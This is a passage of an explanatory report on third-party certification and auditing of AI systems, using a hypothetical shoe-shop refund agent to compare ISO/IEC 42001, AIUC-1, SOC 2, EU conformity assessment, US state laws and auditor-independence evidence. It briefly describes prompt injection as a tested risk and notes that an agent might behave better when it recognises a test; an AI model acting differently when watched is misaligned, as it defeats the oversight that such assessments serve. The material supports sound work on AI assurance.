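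A firm without accreditation can also audit a vendor against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a document that looks much like an accredited certificate. The shoe shop can check for accreditation by looking up the certifier in the accreditation body's register. It should also check that the entry covers AI management, because a firm may be accredited only for something else, such as information security.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

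ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide what to do about them, make named people responsible, and correct failures. It must also state which of the 38 controls listed in an annex it uses and justify leaving out the rest.

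The certifier works in two stages, first reading the documents to decide whether the applicant is ready, then interviewing staff and sampling records to find out whether staff follow the procedures. At the refund agent's vendor, an auditor might ask for the agent's risk assessment, the approval for version 4.2, and the record of what the vendor did when it learned about the split refunds. If the vendor had a procedure for such reports and ignored it, the auditor would record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The vendor would have to correct a major nonconformity before getting the certificate.

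The auditor would not try to talk the agent into a refund. The standard sets no maximum error rate. If the vendor has eight products, the auditor may sample records from only three. The certificate may also cover only one office or one line of business, so the shop should read the scope printed on it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years. If the certifier issued one on 1 March 2026, it would return for a shorter surveillance audit by 1 March 2027 and again in 2028, then carry out a full recertification audit before the certificate expired at the end of February 2029. The AI laboratory might replace the model inside the refund agent several times in that time, and none of the replacements would end the certificate. At the next surveillance audit, the certifier could ask whether the vendor had assessed each change as its procedures require. That would check the vendor's management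 system, but the shop still wouldn't know whether the new version stays within the £200 limit.

The certifier can suspend the certificate if the management system seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or if the vendor won't allow a surveillance audit. If the vendor doesn't fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate. One expensive mistake by the agent wouldn't necessarily lead to suspension or withdrawal, since a well-run company can make a mistake and handle it properly.

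### AIUC-1 certifies an agent

The AIUC-1 certification is closer to what the shop wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The controls address risks such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message or document to take control of an agent.

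AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside audit firm collects the other evidence and writes the report. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. BSI, the British standards body, has since entered the market, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar combination of adversarial testing and structured audit. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, so the scheme has no equivalent of ANAB.

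KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent platform aIQ Capture had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks and checks for made-up answers. The certificate covers only aIQ Capture, so a company buying a different agent from KPMG would need separate evidence. KPMG did not publish the number of failures, so outsiders can't tell how close the platform came to failing or what KPMG fixed as a result of the tests.

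AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so, as Zeltser points out, the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. The refund agent's vendor could submit a version that only recommends refunds, then sell the shop one that also pays them, perhaps under the same name. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Buyers should also look closely at the evidence on safety and on effects on society, because a vendor can sometimes satisfy the controls in those areas with documents alone.

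Between annual audits, AIUC retests the agent every quarter. If an update introduces a fault on a random day and the next test is certain to catch it, the fault lasts an average of a month and a half with quarterly tests and six months with annual tests. If each test has only a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the averages rise to four and a half months and 18 months. At those averages, a fault that causes 20 wrong refunds a month would cause about 90 under quarterly testing and 360 under annual testing. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser recommends also asking the vendor for the latest retest.

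AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba. The updates help the standard keep up with new attacks, but two agents certified nine months apart may have met different requirements. A buyer comparing them needs to know which version of the standard each was certified against.

### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains that the result is an attestation report, although people often call it "SOC 2 certification". The opinion covers the controls in scope for a stated period and does not guarantee that there are no security problems. Unlike a certificate, the report has no expiry date,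 but it becomes less useful as time passes after that period.

A SOC 2 report could show the shop whether the vendor promptly removes former employees' access to the order database. It was not designed to test whether a shopper can persuade the agent to pay twice. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced an offering that combines the two kinds of assessment. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027. For now, most buyers will have to read the two documents separately and check that both cover the same product.

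The SOC 2 criteria may change too. Ten days after Bramwell's article appeared, the AICPA opened a consultation on revising them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

### What counts as evidence that a system complies

An AI certification scheme has to turn words such as "reliable" into things an auditor can check. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues explain how they did this with the Swiss certification company CertX. They derived a list of objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical method.

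| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

The counts show where the researchers found the most material in the source documents. They don't measure importance, since one safety objective could require more work than ten on transparency. The scheme did not yet cover fairness or data privacy, so the shop could not have learned about either from a certificate issued under that version.

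One reliability objective requires the applicant to choose suitable performance metrics, state the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data, and justify the choice. The refund agent's vendor could choose the share of correct decisions as its metric and expect 97 per cent. Another vendor could expect 85 per cent and still meet the objective if its justification was good enough. Letting applicants set their own targets makes sense because an error rate that is tolerable for shoe refunds would be unacceptable in a hospital. But buyers then need to see the target as well as the certificate.

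Forster and colleagues also evaluated 95 technical methods for testing properties such as robustness and explainability, because laws and standards rarely specify which method to use. Where they don't, two certifiers could check the same requirement with tests of very different difficulty.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems before they go on the market. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. The refund agent would not need an assessment, because shoe refunds are not on the list. If the vendor adapted its software to rank people applying for jobs at the shop, the new product would need one.

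The vendor could carry out that assessment itself. For most uses on the list, the Act prescribes internal control, in which the vendor checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. The law does not require an outsider to test a recruitment tool that carries this mark, though a shop manager could easily assume that one had tested it.

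Some systems do need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. For a system that identifies people by their faces, the provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, which examines the quality system and the documentation and can run its own tests. For AI in products such as medical devices, existing product law determines who does the assessment.

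A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for systems on the high-risk list and five for AI in regulated products. The body can renew it after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements. Internal control produces no certificate, so there is no expiry date, but the provider still has to monitor the system after sale.

Under both routes, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the recruitment tool's provider documented from the start that it would retrain the tool each month within certain limits, retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment. If the provider later sold the tool for deciding whom to dismiss, it would need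 a new assessment because the intended purpose would have changed.

When a provider replaces a system's underlying model, it is harder to tell whether the system needs reassessment. If the provider didn't plan for the replacement, the answer depends on whether the new model affects compliance, and the provider may have to repeat much of the assessment to find out. The provider also makes the initial judgement itself, and has a financial incentive to decide that no reassessment is needed. It can reduce the uncertainty by describing in advance which model updates it expects and which tests each one must pass.

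Amendments to the EU AI Act have postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Systems on the Act's high-risk list must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, the date Papakonstantinou and colleagues give. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A vendor that advertises "EU AI Act certification" for a recruitment tool today is therefore either ahead of the legal requirement or using the phrase loosely.

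| Scheme | What it covers | Main evidence | How long it lasts | What can end it early or make it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Serious or persistent failures in the procedures; refusing an audit |
| AIUC-1 | A named agent and the controls around it | AIUC's technical tests and an outside audit | Until the next annual audit, with quarterly retests | A retest that reveals a failure, if AIUC then withdraws the certificate |
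| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems | An accounting firm's examination | No expiry date; it describes a past date or period | Any later change to the controls |
| EU notified body | A high-risk AI system with a stated purpose | Documentation, the quality system, and tests if needed | At most four years, or five in regulated products | A substantial modification; withdrawal by the notified body |
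| EU internal control | The same | The provider's own checks | No expiry date | A substantial modification |

### Where American law requires an outside assessor

The new American state laws apply to the laboratories that build the most capable models, so they would cover the developer of the refund agent's model but not the agent's vendor or the shop. California and New York mainly require disclosure, while Illinois also requires an outside audit.

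California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

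Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, likewise requires published frameworks and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law also sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and the publication of results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an American group that campaigns for such laws. Outsiders will be able to use the published results to compare laboratories assessed under the same law. A separate New York City law already requires independent bias audits of hiring software, a different kind of system.

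Other states are working on rules for who may assess AI systems. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

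Massachusetts may go further by requiring outside evaluators to test leading models for catastrophic risk, under a measure that the state Senate approved in July. Independent testing would add to an audit of a company's compliance, which could conceivably rely on the company's own test results. The House version of the bill has no such provision (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill dies.

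| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessor required? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No, disclosure only |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, disclosure only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yes, annual audits from 2028 |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | In negotiation between the chambers | Yes, if it passes |
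| Federal draft | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Yes, audits every six months, if it passes |

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would apply its audit requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, each developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a federal centre for AI standards. The developer would have to give this organisation unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the audit report would have to describe any material limits on that access.

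The draft has an unusually detailed procedure for findings that go out of date. Suppose the verifier decides on 1 March that a new capability has invalidated its earlier conclusion about a model. It must report this to the federal centre by 8 March. If it takes the full week, the developer has until 15 March to respond with a plan and the verifier's signed opinion on whether it is adequate. By 29 March, the developer must tell the verifier what it has done. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a similar change might not be reviewed until the next surveillance audit.

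The verifier would also have to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond checking whether a company follows its own framework, and it would make it harder for a company with a weak framework to pass. But the verifier would need to estimate both a model's benefits and the probability of a disaster, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The public might not be able to compare their reasoning, since the draft exempts the audit reports from freedom-of-information requests.

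Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, which could suspend the audits in Illinois. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

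### The case for certification

Certificates make evidence easier to compare. Without them, the shop would have to send its own questionnaire to five vendors and interpret answers written by their sales staff. If all five are certified under the same scheme, the shop can start from the same criteria and spend its time on the differences in scope.

Companies could publish more information instead of seeking certification, but this can penalise honest ones. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company which documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and people suing it, while a company that says little avoids this. Buyers also can't verify voluntary disclosures. A certifier can examine sensitive evidence in confidence and tell the public only whether the company met the standard. Buyers learn less than they would from full disclosure, but companies have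 less reason to avoid looking for faults.

A certificate can also help buyers judge a vendor if it costs a careful company less to earn than a careless one. Suppose it brings in £60,000 of extra profit. The careful vendor already keeps good records and would spend £30,000 to qualify, while the careless one would have to rebuild its logging and spend £90,000. Only the careful vendor has a financial reason to apply, so buyers can use the certificate to tell the two apart. The certificate is less useful to buyers when its requirements are easier to fake. If both vendors could pass by buying a set of template policies for £10,000, both would apply and the certificate would no longer distinguish them.

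Certification also sets minimum requirements that a company can't quietly abandon. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft closed its ethics and society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. Companies may have good reasons for such changes, but outsiders often can't tell whether they do. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would have to show at its next surveillance audit who had taken over the work. If nobody had, it could lose the certificate, and its customers would have a reason to ask why.

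Finally, an audit gives a company a deadline for fixing faults. The refund agent's developers may have known for months that nobody tests for split payments, but kept putting the work off in favour of new features. A manager is more likely to find time for the test if its absence could leave the company without a certificate that customers demand. Preparing for the audit may also help, because somebody has to write down who is responsible for each control and will notice if no one is.

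A minimum standard can also become the most that companies do. Papakonstantinou and colleagues criticize regulation for this, and the criticism also applies to pass-or-fail certificates, because a vendor that barely passes gets the same certificate as one that far exceeds the requirements. They propose basing certificates on independently verified outcomes, including benefits to the people affected, which would reward companies for exceeding the minimum. A new product, however, would have to start with a provisional certificate based on tests.

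There is little direct evidence yet that certification makes AI systems safer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite surveys by Bain and IBM in which firms that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. But those surveys concern investment in responsible AI generally, not certification specifically, and better-run firms may do more of both. Much of their remaining case relies on comparisons with healthcare, sustainability and security. AIUC could produce better evidence from its quarterly tests by publishing how many faults it finds in each agent at the first test, how many remain three months later, and how many new ones have appeared. A fall in faults would not prove that certification caused it, because vendors also fix faults for other reasons. But if the same faults kept coming back after certification, buyers would have good reason to doubt that certification changes much.

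## Who pays the assessor and who checks the assessor's work

In most AI assessments, the company being assessed chooses the assessor, pays the fee and helps set the scope. It may also decide whether anyone else reads the report. The assessor has a conflict of interest, because a favourable conclusion is better for its business. This can make results too favourable even if everyone involved is honest.

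### How honest assessors reach favourable results

Suppose the refund agent is a borderline case, and each of five honest firms has a 30 per cent chance of passing it, independently of the others. If the shoe shop picked a firm at random, the agent would have a 30 per cent chance of passing. But the chance that at least one of the five would pass it is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵), and a vendor that has read the firms' earlier reports may be able to guess which one. Strict firms will gradually lose business to lenient ones, even if no firm changes its standards.

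The fee limits how much work the assessor can do. If the vendor accepts the cheapest bid, the assessor might sample 50 orders instead of 200. When 1 order in 100 breaks the £200 limit, the smaller sample has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of those orders, compared with 87 per cent for the larger one. If the sample misses them all, the assessor could truthfully report that it found no violations.

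The hope of another contract can also affect an assessor's judgement calls without the assessor noticing. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

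The vendor can also improve the result by narrowing the scope of the assessment. Suppose the agent makes the wrong decision on 3 per cent of website requests and 12 per cent of phone requests, and a fifth of requests come by phone. Its overall error rate is 4.8 per cent, but an assessment of website requests alone would correctly find 3 per cent.

When vendors control whether their assessments are published, buyers learn less from the published reports as a whole. If ten vendors commission private assessments and the four with bad results don't publish them, buyers see only six good reports. They can't tell whether the six vendors earned those results or the assessors approve everyone.

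An assessor that refuses payment may still depend on the developer for access. METR took no fee for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but it could not repeat the work if Anthropic stopped sharing data. In a reply posted with *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, called this tension "pretty concerning". Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would not threaten its survival. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

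### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants traditionally chose and paid these auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

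They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians visited some plants after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

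Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if the auditors had worked backwards from a passing result.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the experiment merely attracted more honest auditors.

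The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. This average effect was modest and came mostly from the heaviest polluters. The researchers had independent teams measure emissions at the end, so the result doesn't depend on the auditors' reports.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not determine how much each one contributed. A government that adopted central payment without the repeat measurements might get a much smaller effect. AI assessments are also harder to check than pollution audits. A technician can return to the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. To repeat a test of the refund agent, an inspector would need the same model version, instructions and tools, and the vendor may have replaced all three. Many AI assessments also have no limit to compare the result with.

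The plants had a reason to cut emissions because the regulator could penalise them once it had accurate reports. More truthful AI audits would have less effect if nobody acted on the findings.

### Trust seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged them to certify their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (first circulated in 2006), Edelman tested whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy than others. He checked which of about half a million popular sites held seals and compared the results with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked whether sites distributed spyware or sent spam to people who registered.

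SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the other sites. Choosing a site for its seal would therefore have more than doubled a visitor's chance of landing on a bad one, although almost 95 per cent of certified sites were fine. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, because the sites with the most to hide stood to benefit most from a seal, while well-known shops didn't need one.

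Sites with a privacy seal from BBBOnline, a rival with stricter checks, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Adverse selection is therefore avoidable, but a certifier earns less from applicants when it rejects more of them.

The comparison doesn't prove that TRUSTe's payment model caused the difference. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor mostly looked for spyware and spam, so a site could deserve its seal and still get a bad rating. Sites that want a privacy seal are also likely to collect email addresses, which gives them more opportunity to send spam. Edelman was also an adviser to SiteAdvisor.

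Later evidence shows that TRUSTe failed to do some of the checking it advertised. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement over its allegation that TRUSTe had skipped the promised annual recertification in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. Visitors to those sites saw a valid seal and could not tell that nobody had repeated the check.

### New York City's bias audits

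New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post the result on their websites, and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

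impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the shoe shop uses a tool to choose which applicants to interview. The tool selects 80 of 200 men (40 per cent) and 60 of 200 women (30 per cent), so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires these calculations for sex, race and combinations of the two, but not for age or disability.

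American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of unlawful discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The shop could therefore publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws. Supporters of the law expected publicity to pressure employers and applicants to avoid biased tools.

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing Work* (2024) found 19 in a city with thousands of employers, and five of those came from software developers that the law doesn't cover. In a larger search, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports.

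These numbers don't measure how many employers are breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Two employers with the same tool could reach opposite conclusions. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be ignoring the law.

For *Auditing Work*, researchers also interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, after inviting 42. The interviewees described several problems with independence and evidence:

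- Many audited companies they already had a relationship with, and two thought the fee could make independence difficult.
- Some early audits came from another department of the employer itself, on the theory that this was independent enough.
- The city gave little guidance on which data to use. One auditor said it would be easy to "pick rows that would give stellar results", though the auditor denied doing so.
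- Some clients had no records of applicants' race or sex, so auditors guessed from names, which the rules prohibit. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.
- Software vendors often resisted handing over data, since the law puts the duty on employers.

The auditors disagreed about whether an auditor may also advise the client. Some offered advice on reducing bias along with their audits. One said that working closely with clients had improved the data and therefore the audit. Others thought someone who gives advice can no longer judge the result independently, and two of them refused to call themselves auditors for that reason. Both positions are reasonable, but a shop that reads two reports can't easily tell which kind of auditor wrote each.

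The interviews come from the law's first six months, so practices may have changed, and not every known auditor agreed to take part. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published by the Office of the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, covers a longer period. It examined the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, it failed to direct three-quarters of them correctly. Even a perfect helpline might not have produced many complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know what the software did.

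The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. These were not proven violations, but the difference suggests that employers had little reason to fear being caught.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should establish for their most capable models:

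1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and whether a model gains access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
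4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company responds.

The fourth layer addresses part of the incentive problem, because an auditor who reports to independent directors is less exposed to pressure from the managers whose work is under review. But the directors still work for the company, and the accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

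The accord doesn't define who counts as independent. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai points out that it also lacks rules on assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One of them might hire the firm that helped design its controls. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her proposals include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would bring business to firms like hers and make it harder for competitors to enter the market. She also praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, whose standard Schellman audits against.

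Anyone can check whether the accord contains a definition, so her commercial interest doesn't make the criticism wrong. It is a better reason for caution about the remedies, because her firm would benefit more from some than from others. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, acknowledges this shared interest and argues that a credible market would protect the public as well as shielding careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals.

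On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company may therefore choose its auditor before it has settled the standards the auditor is meant to check. Its board committee will "aim to" meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

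### Remedies and their costs

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. In an effective system, assessors would need to cover those risks and harms and be free to reach conclusions that the company dislikes. The center cites New York's law as an example of a scope too narrow to change what employers do.

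An assessment's findings should also have consequences. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) noted that assessments against a defined standard can lead to actions such as compulsory repairs or a refusal to let a product onto the market. New York's audits produce a number, but nobody has to act on that number, however low it is.

Several remedies would make assessors more independent, each at a cost.

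| Remedy | How it would work for the refund agent | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report states who paid, what else the assessor sells to the vendor, and who could change the text | Cheap, but readers may not know how far to discount the result |
| Cooling-off period | An assessor can't audit the agent within, say, a year of working for the vendor | Fewer people with the necessary skills are available |
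| Accreditation | An outside body checks the assessor's competence and impartiality | Fees and delays, which are hardest on small assessors |
| Pooled payment | All vendors pay into a fund, which pays the assessors | Someone has to run the fund and set fair fees |
| Assigned assessors | A regulator or a lottery chooses the assessor | The assessor may know little about refund agents |
| Inspection of auditors | A public body repeats some of the assessor's work | Needs staff, legal powers and access to the vendor's records |

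Disclosing an assessor's financial incentives is the easiest safeguard to introduce, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure is still useful to a buyer who can respond by choosing a different vendor or asking for a second assessment.

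Financial auditing already has stricter rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, bars auditors from selling certain other services to the listed companies they audit. It also bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Similar rules would burden AI assessment more, because many specialists have worked for the few companies that build leading models.

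Pooled payment and assignment deal most directly with the incentive to be lenient, since an assessor can't win clients that way. They work best when there are many competent assessors and the systems are fairly similar. A lottery among 30 firms could work for AI customer-service agents, for example. But only a few organisations may have the expertise to assess an unreleased model from a leading laboratory, and the laboratory may refuse to show its secrets to one it doesn't trust. A regulator could instead let the laboratory reject one or two names from a short list, which would protect secrets better but give the laboratory back some influence over who assesses it.

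Public money could increase the number of assessors. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office and member states to support the market through grants, competitions and other funding. It also wants the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme. Public funding would make taxpayers bear costs that companies could afford, and assessors might become cautious about criticising the government that funds them.

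An inspection body deters careless work if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an assessor saves £8,000 by skipping half the tests on the refund agent. If inspectors recheck one audit in five and always notice the missing tests, a penalty above £40,000 means the assessor loses money on average by skipping them. If inspectors notice only half the time, the penalty has to exceed £80,000. A small assessor might be unable to pay that, so a ban from the work could deter it better than a fine. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created such a body for financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and funded it mainly through a levy on the listed companies whose auditors it inspects.

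### Professional standards in the United Kingdom

In its 2025 roadmap, the British government considered three ways to improve the quality of assessors: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, such as a method for bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose to begin with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. The roadmap did not cover the certification of AI products.

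Certified processes would make assessments more consistent, but certification can be slow and expensive. The department cites a cybersecurity product scheme in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms did not take part because of the cost. Certifying a bias-audit method could also lead people to believe that experts agree on it when they don't, and would make it harder for the assessor to improve the method. Accreditation would give assessment firms credibility, but few of the standards it would need exist yet.

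Starting with individuals also has problems. Experts would first have to agree on what an AI assessor should know, and training courses would have to follow. The department found it hard to judge the quality of existing qualifications, none of which came from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service. It thought it might be too early to create a regulated profession.

ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) suggests that assessors need not wait for entirely new rules, because ISAE 3000, an existing international standard for assurance work, can apply to AI. ICAEW notes that people disagree about whether the standard is sufficient. ICAEW is a professional body for accountants, and its members would be well placed to sell such work.

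In June 2026, a consortium began preparing for the new profession of AI assurance. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its first-year tasks: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a list of the information that assessors need from clients. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names the founding members, who include the accreditation service, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and BSI, which sells AI certification. People who do the work know most about it, but they may favour standards that their own organisations already meet.

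If a professional register could remove assessors for bad work, as medical and legal registers can, its members would have a personal reason to resist pressure from clients. A voluntary code has no such penalty. Even if registration were compulsory, the refund agent's vendor could ask five registered assessors for quotes and hire the most lenient.

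## What passing a test shows about behaviour in use

Suppose the refund agent's vendor hires an assessor who has no reason to be lenient. The assessor runs 300 new test conversations with the agent, marks them carefully and finds no wrong decisions. The agent could still make about ten wrong decisions a day at a retailer that handles 1,000 refund requests daily. It could make many more if the retailer's shoppers differ from the ones in the test, or if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

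### The rule of three

If the agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that failed half the time would almost never pass 300 tests in a row, so the assessor can rule that rate out. To find the highest rate that the result leaves open, the assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

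(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 1,000 requests a day |
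|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 every 1,000 days |

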